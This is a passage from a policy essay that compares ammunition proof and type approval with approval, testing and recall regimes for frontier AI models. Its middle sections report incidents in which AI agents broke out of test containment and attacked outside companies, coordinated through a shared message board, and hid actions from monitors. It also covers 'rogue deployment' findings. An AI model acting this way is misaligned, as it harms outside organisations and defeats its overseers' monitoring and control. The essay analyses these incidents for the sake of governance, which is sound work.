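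The correction goes wrong if the altered model fails in different ways from the original. Reichherzer and colleagues found one programming task on which importance sampling underestimated the failure rate by a factor of nearly 80, because the altered model rarely wrote the faulty programs that mattered. Their own method compares a model before and after safety training, pushes it back past its earlier state until failures become frequent, and extrapolates from there to the real model's failure rate. With about 1,000 marked answers per measurement, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the true rate, including some rates below one in 10,000. They tested the method only on short pieces of code from one eight-billion-parameter model.

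In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated rates as low as one in a billion. Measuring such a rate to within 10% by repeated trials alone would take about 100 billion trials. They instead retrained a copy of the model to produce the rare event, then corrected for the change. For events rarer than one in ten million, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as repeated trials. But most of the events were harmless, such as the appearance of a particular word, because the researchers needed to know the true rates. The models were also very small by current standards, with at most 2.6 billion parameters.

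In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) test the original model instead of building an altered one. They monitor its answers as it writes them and focus more of the testing on partial answers that look likely to end in failure. On safety tasks, including with large modern models, this was more efficient than simply repeating the test.

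These methods can save a tester a lot of computing, but they don't yet justify a pass mark of one failure in a million for a frontier model. They estimate how often failures the tester has already defined will occur, mostly on requests the tester has already chosen. Nobody has checked their estimates against known failure rates that low in a model working for hours with real tools, where a single trial may be expensive.

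A regulator who adopted one of these methods would also have to decide whether underestimates or overestimates are worse. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared several methods on small models, for events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Some methods often estimated exactly zero because they had found no examples, while others tended to estimate too high. The best method depended on how heavily the comparison penalised underestimates. C.I.P. already treats underestimates as the worse error for ammunition, since a smaller sample brings a larger K, which makes a batch harder to approve. An AI rule could do the same by judging each model on the upper end of the estimated range, so that developers who tested less would find it harder to pass.

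## What exactly is approved, and when approval lapses

Thirty test shots can support a conclusion about 400,000 cartridges only if the cartridges are alike. C.I.P. therefore defines which cartridges count as one group and which changes require a new test.

### Types and lots

The rules of the London and Birmingham Proof Houses identify a cartridge type by the calibre name in C.I.P.'s tables or by the maker's trade name. A lot is much narrower than a type, because its cartridges must come from series production on one loading machine, and a new lot begins whenever any component changes. If a factory switches to another make of primer at noon, the afternoon's cartridges are a new lot, even though the powder, bullet and case are the same.

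Small changes can matter because the components interact. A hotter primer lights the powder faster, and a case with thicker walls leaves less room for the gas, so either can raise the pressure. Because every change counts, nobody has to argue about which ones are important. This strictness adds little work, since a new lot needs only the ordinary lot test, not a new type approval.

A large enough change in a cartridge's performance creates a new type. For example, if a maker loads an approved shotgun cartridge above the standard pressure, C.I.P. treats it as a new high-performance type, which needs its own approval, lot tests and inspections.

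Anyone who refills used cartridge cases for sale takes over the maker's responsibilities. They must remove all the earlier marks, add their own and state on the box that the cartridges are refilled. The original approval covered a powder charge and a bullet that have since been replaced.

Type approval has no expiry date. It lasts as long as official inspections show that the maker can still test properly and that the ammunition still meets the limits.

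### When a gun falls out of proof

A proof mark applies to a single gun in the condition it was in when it survived the overload test. If a gunsmith later widens the bore, the barrel wall becomes thinner and the old test is a poor guide to its strength. In Britain, a shotgun is out of proof once someone has widened the bore by more than 0.2 mm beyond the marked size and so weakened the barrel. The law then treats the gun as if it had never been tested. Converting a barrel, for example from a fixed choke to interchangeable ones, puts it out of proof as soon as the work begins.

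Wear from ordinary shooting doesn't count under the British rule, although it can also thin a barrel. If it did, owners could hardly know when their gun had become illegal to sell. C.I.P., however, lists a loss of strength in the material as a ground for re-proof and lets member states require a new proof at regular intervals.

A gun's barrel, chamber and locking mechanism have to withstand the gas pressure. Under C.I.P. rules, replacing one of these parts requires no new test if the new part has already passed proof and fits without further work. The gun must go back to the proof house if a gunsmith has to file or machine the part in a way that may weaken it.

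C.I.P. is thus stricter about changes to cartridges than about changes to guns. This is reasonable because a lot test is part of a factory's routine, whereas re-proof means sending in a finished gun and exposing it to another overload. Britain also judges each gun by the rules in force when it last passed proof, so later, tighter rules don't apply to guns already proved there.

### Cartridges that need no approval

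C.I.P. exempts several kinds of cartridge without giving its reasons, but they are fairly easy to work out.

A maker may send small quantities of an experimental cartridge to outside users for trials before the type test. These cartridges carry no C.I.P. mark, and the exemption ends when mass production begins. The exemption is needed because the type test uses cartridges from series production, normally from a lot of at least 3,000, and a design still in development has no such lot.

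People may also load small quantities for themselves or, free of charge, for friends. The person who loads these cartridges is often the one who fires them, and so has good reason to be careful. Testing would also be impractical, since the pressure test alone would use 20 rounds from a batch of perhaps 50.

Proof cartridges are exempt if the proof house loads them itself or buys them directly from a maker in the same country. They go straight to people who know the cartridges are overloaded.

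State forces are largely outside the system because C.I.P.'s decision covers commercial ammunition. Unlike a retail buyer, an army can write its own specification, test what it buys and match the ammunition to its own guns.

All these exemptions would be riskier for AI. Someone who fine-tunes a model at home, training it further on their own examples, is like a hunter loading a few rounds. But a single copy of a model with internet access can affect thousands of strangers, so "small quantities" would be a poor test. An AI exemption would have to depend on what the model can do and which systems it can reach. An army's model could also harm people who never agreed to the army's testing standards.

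### Weights, versions and whole systems

An AI regulator could approve the weights alone. A tester can easily identify them by computing a checksum, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. The developer could then prove that the released file is the one that passed. But the same weights are much more dangerous with access to a company's payment system than in a chat window.

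Customers are more familiar with a dated version, which a company offers under a model name and a release date. The date usually identifies a fixed set of weights, but the company can still change the filters around them.

People use the whole system, which includes the weights, instructions, tools and safeguards, and details that look trivial can matter. The sandbox experiments showed that explaining the rules to a model can make it escape far less often. But if approval covered the whole system, a customer who edited one sentence of the instructions would have an untested product.

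OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-time test of what a model can do as a lower bound, because better elicitation and scaffolding (the software and tools around a model) may bring out more ability later. A test result can therefore go out of date even if nobody changes the weights.

C.I.P. tests a cartridge in nearly the tightest legal chamber to avoid testing it in every rifle. An AI regulator could similarly approve a set of weights for use with a stated list of tools and permissions, after testing the most dangerous combination on the list. Customers could then use any combination on the list without a new test. This approach is weaker for AI because a chamber has a legal minimum size, whereas somebody may invent a more powerful tool next month. The approval would have to exclude such tools until someone had tested them.

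### One approved model after three changes

Suppose an insurance company uses an approved model to answer letters. It fine-tunes the model on 20,000 old letters and then connects it to the company's payment system. A month later, the developer updates the model but keeps the product name.

Under a rule like the one for lots, the answer depends on what counts as a component. The table compares two versions of such a rule with current law:

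| Change | Lot rule for weights only | Lot rule for the whole system | EU rules on general-purpose models | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer fine-tunes | new test | new test | the insurer becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original computing power | no report from the insurer |
| Insurer adds payment tools | no test | new test | no new model | no report from the insurer |
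| Developer updates | new test | new test | normally the same model at a later stage | new report if the model is substantially modified |

A rule like the one for guns would be more selective. Fine-tuning would require a new test because it alters the part that matters most. The payment tool would not, if a tester had already tried it with this model and it needed no changes. The update would need its own test because it replaces the weights. The insurer would then have to repeat its fine-tuning on the new weights, which is like machining a new part to fit, and test the result again.

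Under the strict rule, 10,000 business customers each making one change a week would need 520,000 tests a year. Officials could not run them all, but the checks could be short and automatic, and only new weights from the developer would need the full test. The lot test for ammunition is likewise a smaller version of the type test.

Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The developer's own later versions count as the same model if they come from the same large initial training run, but the developer must still manage the model's risks throughout its life.

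California requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Unlike ammunition makers, who do not write their own definition of a lot, large developers decide for themselves which modifications are substantial, though they must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide.

The computing power used to modify a model is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous the modification is. Further training of a 100-billion-parameter model on a million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations. If the original training took 10²⁵, the EU's one-third limit would be more than five million times as high. Yet a million tokens can be plenty to train away a model's refusals. Similarly, a gunsmith can ruin a barrel by removing very little steel, so the British rule is based on the size of the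 bore rather than the hours of work.

The EU's AI Act has something closer to re-proof for AI systems in high-risk uses, such as hiring. A system needs a new assessment after any change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The rule depends on the effect of a change rather than its size, but it covers listed uses and not general-purpose models as such.

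### What approval regulation needs

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether the American system of drug approval would suit frontier models. It defines approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a regulator's power to veto a later step, such as release, based on the results. Companies test more carefully when a veto depends on the results, and the regulator can insist on good methods because it needs those results to decide. By this definition, type approval of ammunition is also approval regulation.

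Carpenter and Ezell set out the conditions that make the system work for drugs:

- The regulator can identify the product and the company responsible for it.
- Tests can measure the important risks.
- The regulator can see that companies are developing a product and testing it.
- The industry is small enough to supervise.

Defining the approved product is particularly hard for AI because companies all along the distribution chain can modify a model. Fine-tuning can change its behaviour or abilities, and so can new software around it. Carpenter and Ezell also raise the opposite difficulty, that a newly trained model with nearly the same design and data as an old one might not count as new.

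The definition also affects how regulators can use reports of faults. A drug regulator can combine reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. If an AI model gives dangerous advice after a hospital has fine-tuned it, the regulator doesn't know whether a bank's version has the same fault. When a shooter complains about a box of ammunition, its lot number identifies the other cartridges made with the same components. AI developers could similarly give every modified model a version number and record which model it came from. This would help regulators trace related versions, but it wouldn't show whether those versions share a fault.

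Carpenter and Ezell considered it harder to enforce tests and restrictions, and to assess catastrophic risks that lack the large samples and well-defined harms of medicine, than to define the product. They did not conclude that approval was impossible. American drug regulation began in 1906 without the power to block new drugs, added review before sale in the 1930s, and required proof of effectiveness only from 1962.

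Since 2024, the EU has set a numerical rule for when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible, and California has required developers to disclose their own criteria for modified models. Testers most need to know which modifications make a model more dangerous, and neither the EU nor California has established this.

Carpenter and Ezell also asked whether approval should begin before release. They pointed out that a failed drug usually sits on a shelf, whereas someone could steal an unreleased model or use it unsafely. They suggested that approval might have to cover large training runs, some later modifications or even the operation of data centres. Events in 2026 have made that suggestion much more persuasive.

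### Harm before release

A proof house can wait to test cartridges until just before they are sold because unsold cartridges endanger few people. They could explode in a fire or injure someone at the factory, but separate laws on explosives and workplaces cover those risks. Testing is also dangerous, and British rules allow a proof master to refuse a gun that would be unusually dangerous for staff to load or fire.

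A developer can put an unreleased model to work on thousands of computers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to the test. *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) reports that one of the models was already public and another was still in testing. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also broke into four other services.

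OpenAI explains in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the models had reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their full abilities. Good elicitation therefore made the test more dangerous, much as the extra powder a proof house adds makes a shot more dangerous. A compulsory test before release would not have prevented the attack, because it happened during a test.

Freedman and Hadfield recount that Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had earlier broken into three other companies. A contractor had mistakenly given a test environment internet access, and nobody noticed the intrusions at the time. Moving such tests to a government institute would not remove the danger, since Mythos 5 attempted an attack during a UK AISI test.

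In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), OpenAI said that more capable models are riskier to develop and test internally. It had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. Its largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI also expanded its automatic monitoring, which it estimated would add roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored activity.

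TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) dates a later incident to September 20. A research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until October 1. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes how the company used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. The exercise also uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other organisations use.

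OpenAI then resumed both training and internal use, with no internet access for frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The pause is good evidence that a developer can stop, test its containment and make repairs without waiting for a release date. But OpenAI itself decided when to stop and when the repairs were good enough. A check at the point of sale would not have applied, because the company was not selling the research model.

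C.I.P.'s exemption for experimental cartridges would be a bad rule to copy for AI models. A faulty experimental cartridge can injure the person who fires it and perhaps someone nearby, whereas an experimental model may be more capable than any model on sale, have weaker safeguards, and can reach organisations that have never heard of the experiment.

### Checks before training and internal use

British gunmakers can submit an unfinished barrel for provisional proof, which is voluntary and comes before the compulsory proof of the finished gun. This lets a maker find a bad barrel before doing more work on it. An early check on an AI model would have to be compulsory, since it would protect outsiders as well as the developer's investment.

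OpenAI has already accepted part of this reasoning. Its 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level, whatever the plans for release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before training resumed, goes further and says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company's long-term aim is for these documents to become full safety cases, which are structured arguments backed by evidence.

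OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company relies mainly on containment during research, adds alignment tests and close monitoring when staff begin to use the model, and guards against large-scale misuse after release. These checkpoints are better than the single one before sale, because each comes before more people or systems are exposed to the model.

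Companies still largely set these rules themselves. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the EU, covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks from models that get around oversight. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed giving the government power to block risky training.

Freedman and Hadfield support the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress under which licensed outside organisations would evaluate whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. They would examine how the company manages risk rather than the model itself. Approval could therefore remain valid after a monthly update and cover models that never go on sale. It would also be less specific, since a company with a sound framework can still produce a dangerous model.

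In November 2026, OpenAI announced *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in which outside groups including METR and Apollo Research examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Such assessors can start before there is a product. BNN Bloomberg reports that in a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

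Before a training run starts, there is no finished model to test, but an inspector can examine the containment, the monitoring and the plan for stopping the run, much as a proof house inspects a maker's gauges and pressure barrels before the type test. The inspector could also have existing agents try to break out of the containment, as OpenAI did. But the model in training may become better at escaping than those agents, so one inspection at the start would not be enough for a long run.

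## Who runs the tests, who pays and who can refuse

When a proof house inspects an ammunition factory, its staff fire some cartridges, but they mainly check whether the maker's own tests are reliable.

### What a maker may test itself

The proof house carries out the type test and the periodic inspections itself and may let the maker run only the lot tests. Under the rules of the London and Birmingham Proof Houses, a maker needs three things to get this permission: instruments for measuring dimensions and pressure, staff who can use them, and ammunition that has passed the type test. The proof house first checks the maker's pressure equipment with reference cartridges or calibrated barrels. It also examines the guns the maker will use for functional safety tests.

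The maker must number every test result and keep the records available to the proof house. A maker who fired three samples and reported only the best one would have to leave a gap in the numbers or falsify a record. The inspection, held at least every three years, includes a new test of one lot of each type. If the proof house finds a fault, it sets a deadline for correcting it and withdraws the permission if the maker does nothing.

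Three years is a long time between visits, but the Birmingham Proof House also requires makers to keep sending in their test data, and it monitors ammunition on the market. A maker that sells cartridges worse than its records suggest therefore risks being caught between inspections.

The proof house inspects importers at least once a year if they bring in cartridges from outside the C.I.P. countries and are not authorized to test them. It can't easily visit the foreign factory, so it asks for test certificates, depending on the size of the imports, and tests every type imported that year. An AI regulator could likewise check developers more often if it cannot inspect their test records.

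A maker who wants to replace the standard sample with checks during manufacture must submit a plan in advance, and the plan must fully comply with C.I.P.'s safety provisions. An AI developer might similarly submit a plan for tests at fixed points during training.

The maker remains responsible for the ammunition even if another company runs the lot tests. The maker also has little chance of finding a lenient examiner abroad, because each country's proof authority normally handles the ammunition made on its territory.

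### Guilds, guardians and state offices

The British gun trade has long played a large part in supervising itself. The London proof house belongs to the Gunmakers' Company, a trade guild, and a board of guardians runs the one in Birmingham. Both bodies get their powers from Acts of Parliament. They write the rules of proof together, but a minister must approve any change. In 1868 that minister was the Secretary of State for War, and by 2006 it was the Secretary of State for Trade and Industry.

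Italy's national proof house is a public body. A royal decree created it in 1910, and it began work ten years later in Brescia and nearby Gardone Val Trompia. In 1997 it opened a branch inside the headquarters of the gunmaker Benelli. Germany's proof houses are state authorities, and the one in Munich belongs to Bavaria's office for weights and measures.

A gunmakers' guild that tests guns and a public inspector with a branch in a gunmaker's building are both at risk of capture, which means coming to serve the industry they oversee. Common limits reduce that risk. C.I.P.'s member states vote on the maximum pressure, so a friendly official can't raise it for a local factory, and a proof house in another country can fire the same cartridges and compare the results. Testers are also checked. UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, listed the Birmingham laboratory in its *Schedule of Accreditation*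 (2021) as approved to measure pressures up to 6,000 bar by C.I.P.'s method.

Proof houses, whoever owns them, charge for their tests, so the industry pays part of the cost of its own supervision. But a maker that dislikes a result can't stop paying, because it needs the mark to sell its product. The tests needn't delay sales much. The Birmingham Proof House quotes a lead time of seven days for proof and certification.

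### Money, access and time for AI testers

The main outside testers of frontier models have much less power than a proof house:

| Tester | Who pays | Access | Time | Publication | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | US government | by agreement, sometimes without safeguards | about a month before release | publishes some results | none of its own |
| UK AISI | British government | by agreement | by agreement | publishes some results | none |
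| METR | donors, with free use of models from developers | by invitation | from six days to a month in two recent cases | developers may remove confidential material | none |
| Private auditors | usually the developer | by contract | by contract | by contract | none |

CAISI has little money for its task. *Check Before Launch*, a memo by Sexton (2026) for the think tank Third Way, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million. That figure comes from a paper by another think tank, the Institute for Progress, rather than an official budget document. Sexton wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year.

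In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release. Developers may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

President Trump's executive order of 2 June asks for a month's access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). A month is long enough for automated tests and for a planning trial like the one Anthropic ran on Opus 4, but probably too short for a study in which novices practise for weeks in a laboratory. Outsiders have also had trouble judging how the government uses the time. That September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and its allies wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework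 for these reviews.

Nevertheless, on 12 June the government issued an export control directive that in effect suspended worldwide access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Sexton writes that another company had found a jailbreak and alerted officials who had played no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining its decision. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners at first. It released the model publicly in July after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

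In the United States, the power to refuse a model belongs to political officials, who don't have to wait for a CAISI test or follow its result. When a proof house rejects a lot, the maker learns which limit the cartridges exceeded and by how much, but the Fable 5 order gave other developers no such guidance.

The British government pays for UK AISI, whose predecessor started in 2023 with £100 million. The institute is not a regulator and needs developers' consent to test unreleased models. It has still published results that were awkward for a developer and for itself, including that Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during one of the institute's tests.

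### Six days at OpenAI

METR, a nonprofit research group, investigated the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI's models carried out in July 2026. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, worked at OpenAI for six days in total. The plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to clarify questions and fill gaps in the data.

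METR took no payment, but it accepted free credits for OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. CAISI's reported budget would cover that amount 37 times, with almost nothing left for salaries.

OpenAI chose the period to investigate and the seven questions to answer. It excluded earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to its own systems, and its plans for repairs. Within those limits, the investigators received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and raw reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had shared a message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

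OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions. This practice is useful because readers learn whether the tester thinks the cuts matter, even if they can't see what is missing.

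METR also admits that its staff knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced some of their decisions in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions.

Readers who commented on the forum copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, were more critical. They pointed out that METR could not query the internal model mainly responsible for the attack. OpenAI said it had also closed that model to its own researchers. METR had so little time that it relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the incident. One reader wrote that the result "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could cut the text and refuse access next time.

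That goes too far, because METR drew its own conclusions from a large body of evidence and published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. But the reader is right about future access. A proof house doesn't depend on an ammunition maker's goodwill for its next inspection. Some AI testers depend less on developers' goodwill than others. A Redwood staff member, replying to a reader of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, wrote that losing official relationships with developers would not threaten Redwood's existence.

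Invited testers can also reach unwelcome conclusions about several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a month-long pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge.

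### Auditors whom the developer pays

On 29 September 2026, the White House released an accord with large AI companies that calls for outside auditors or evaluators to check the companies' controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's company sells such audits and could benefit from stricter entry rules, but the objection is sound because the accord doesn't bar a firm from designing a developer's controls and then certifying them.

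Payment creates a further problem because, under the FRONTIER Act, developers would pay the licensed organisations that audit them. Sexton warns that badly designed rules could lead these auditors to approve models without proper scrutiny. Gunmakers also pay their testers, but they have far less choice of who tests their guns. An AI developer who can choose among ten licensed auditors may prefer the least demanding one.

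The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rely entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by outside assessors they have selected. It proposes a clearinghouse that would provide accreditation and funding. If the clearinghouse also assigned the assessors, they could report a bad result without losing the next contract.

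Evaluators have begun to write rules for their own independence. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, has published a standard, AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found that the standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. A developer could therefore offer a well-paid job to an evaluator who is testing its model. The standard also lets donors to testing organisations hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

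Disclosure rules could deal with job offers and donors' shares, but stopping a developer from shutting out a critical tester would require a legal right of access.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, notes that companies also hire outsiders for their expertise or for extra staff during busy periods of testing. This work is meant to help the developer more than to check its claims that a model is safe. It can improve a test, but a company would mislead its customers by presenting it as independent approval.

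### CDT's conditions for a sound assessment

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, supports outside assessment if it is well designed. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poor system could overlook the most serious risks or protect AI companies more than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. Keeping ammunition makers responsible for their cartridges, whoever tests them, helps guard against the danger of testing that protects companies.

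Miranda Bogen of CDT set out what effective oversight needs in a talk. According to Bogen (2025), in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, those in charge should:

- define clear goals
- choose a mix of methods that suits the goals
- set specific metrics
- fund independent oversight

Bogen's team sorted hundreds of assessment methods by scope and independence, and found that each involves a trade-off between access and credibility. A developer's own staff can see almost everything, but outsiders have reason to doubt their conclusions, while an adversarial auditor is easier to believe but may see very little.

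Ammunition approval meets these conditions fairly well. It has a narrow goal, a clear metric (pressure in bar), and separate tests for dimensions, pressure and function. The maker does the routine testing and an official body can repeat it, which lessens the conflict between access and credibility. AI testing is weakest on goals and metrics. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) finds that there is little agreement about the key risks and that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. More money for auditors would not solve either problem by itself.

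### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be more like the British proof houses than a government department, and is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under federal oversight.

The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, wherever it came from and whether or not its weights were public. At first, developers would share these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the body had shown that its tests worked, these models would have to pass them before anyone could deploy them in the United States. Models below the thresholds, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

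Hassabis would have the body develop its first tests in consultation with the developers, then later write its own and keep them secret. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter. It would also work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on national security, and could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

Most of the money would probably come from industry, because the testing body would need top researchers and a great deal of computing power. Birmingham's gunmakers also paid for their proof house, and industry money need not corrupt a tester if every company has to pay regardless of the result. But Hassabis doesn't specify such a levy or limit how many board seats the companies may hold. A few very large developers would presumably supply much of the budget, and many testers might hope to work for them one day, so each of these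 developers would have more influence than a single gunmaker had in Birmingham.

Several people whose companies the proposal would affect praised it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, according to Peers in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Dario Amodei prefers an agency like the one that regulates American aviation, with the power to block unsafe models. According to Axios, the two plans differ mainly in who holds the authority. A government agency would depend less on the companies, but the Fable 5 order shows the risk that politicians will override the testers.

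### Self-testing when the developer knows more

A proof house knows less than the ammunition maker about some things, such as the powder recipe. But it knows at least as much about measuring pressure, and it can fire cartridges from the same lot on its own equipment. An AI institute often lacks this advantage because testing a model well requires knowing it. The developer's engineers know which prompts and tools suit the model, what data they trained it on and which tests it nearly failed.

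Supervision could still expose a careless or dishonest report. Suppose a developer reports the results of 1,000 test tasks, and 5% of them are wrong. An institute that reran 60 tasks chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the wrong results. It would have to repeat each task several times, since a model's answers vary, but this would still cost much less than doing all the testing itself. The institute should reveal which tasks it will repeat only after the developer has handed in its results. Numbered records, like those of an ammunition maker, would also make it harder to leave out bad runs. But a spot check can't reveal that the developer failed to think of a test or put too little effort into one.

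Supervised self-testing could work reasonably well for everyday errors, hijacking and refusals. An institute can define what counts as a failure and repeat a sample of the developer's tests. After release, it can also test the model through an ordinary customer account, much as a proof house checks ammunition on the market. Developers have a commercial reason to find errors and hijacking flaws, because their customers suffer from them.

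When a developer tests its model for dangerous abilities, a regulator can usually accept a report that the model could help someone build a biological weapon, since the company then has to pay for stronger safeguards. A report that the model could not help is much weaker evidence, so outsiders should try to prove it wrong. They should have a version of the model without safeguards, the means to retrain it, and the developer's own notes on how to get the best results.

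A regulator must also be able to take over testing that it has left to developers. When a proof house withdraws a maker's permission to test, its own laboratory can run the tests instead. CAISI could hardly do all the testing of a large developer's models on $15 million a year, so threatening to do so would have little effect. On that budget, it would do better to leave routine tests to the developers, check a sample of those tests, and spend most of its effort looking for dangerous abilities that developers say their models lack.

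## Marks, recalls and recognition across borders

An ammunition maker that loses its proof house's approval may no longer print the inspection mark on its boxes. Without the mark, it can't legally supply cartridges to civilians in any C.I.P. country.

### The ban and the box

The current rule is C.I.P.'s Decision XXXVI-23, which came into force on 21 June 2024 and appears in Český úřad pro zkoušení zbraní a střeliva's *Věstník mimořádné č. 2/2024* (2024), a Czech official gazette. It applies to cartridges that a company gives away as well as those it sells. Only the person who loaded a cartridge at home may fire it, whereas the British rules of 2006 let shooters give home-loaded cartridges to friends.

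The 1969 Convention contains no penalties, so each member state enforces the ban through its own law. Germany's is the *Beschussgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, 2002), which covers the testing and approval of guns and ammunition. Makers and importers may supply ammunition commercially only if the authority has approved its type and designation, according to *Munition*, a notice from Baden-Württemberg's regional authorities (Regierungspräsidien Baden-Württemberg). Britain's maximum fine for selling an unproved gun is £5,000. A large ammunition manufacturer would worry much more about losing the mark, which would shut it out of sixteen countries.

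A proof house needs the box to identify a faulty cartridge's lot, but each cartridge carries the maker's mark on its base or case, so a loose one can still be traced to the factory. The London and Birmingham Proof Houses allow two to eight boxes in a sample, depending on the size of the lot, to have a faulty maker's name, lot number or approval mark. They allow no box to lack a required warning about ricochets or high-performance ammunition, presumably because the shooter needs those warnings before firing.

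### A complaint about one lot

Suppose several shooters in Munich report that shotgun cartridges from one Italian lot kick unusually hard. The Munich proof house can buy a few boxes and test them. If it suspects a fault, it must contact the proof house whose mark is on the box, in this case the Italian one.

The responsible proof house then runs a counter-test on its own equipment. This matters because the maker's gauge may be why the lot passed. If the complaint is justified and the maker cannot fix the problem immediately, the proof house decides whether to withdraw the lot and informs the other member states through C.I.P.'s bureau in Brussels.

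If the only fault is excessive pressure, the proof house may let the maker relabel the cartridges and sell them as high-performance ammunition, for guns that have passed a stronger proof. The maker would have to mark every cartridge as well as every box. Rifle cartridges have no high-performance category, so the maker can't relabel a rifle lot this way.

In urgent cases, the Munich proof house doesn't have to wait for Italy. Under the British text, a member state may order a dangerous lot off its own market at once, provided it tells the bureau immediately. The 2024 rules also let a proof house directly instruct the maker to withdraw the rest of the lot.

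Under C.I.P. rules, a maker that learns of a problem must report it to its proof house, even if nobody else has noticed. If a lot fails a proof house test and the maker can't correct the fault, the proof house must publish the failure on C.I.P.'s website. A maker that leaves faults uncorrected can lose the right to use the mark even before its next regular inspection.

The system still has gaps. Proof houses may check ammunition on sale in shops, but Český úřad pro zkoušení zbraní a střeliva lists these checks as optional. Withdrawal also works best on stock that dealers still hold, because a hunter who has already bought a box has to hear about the problem and compare the lot number.

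### Recalls without a compulsory mark

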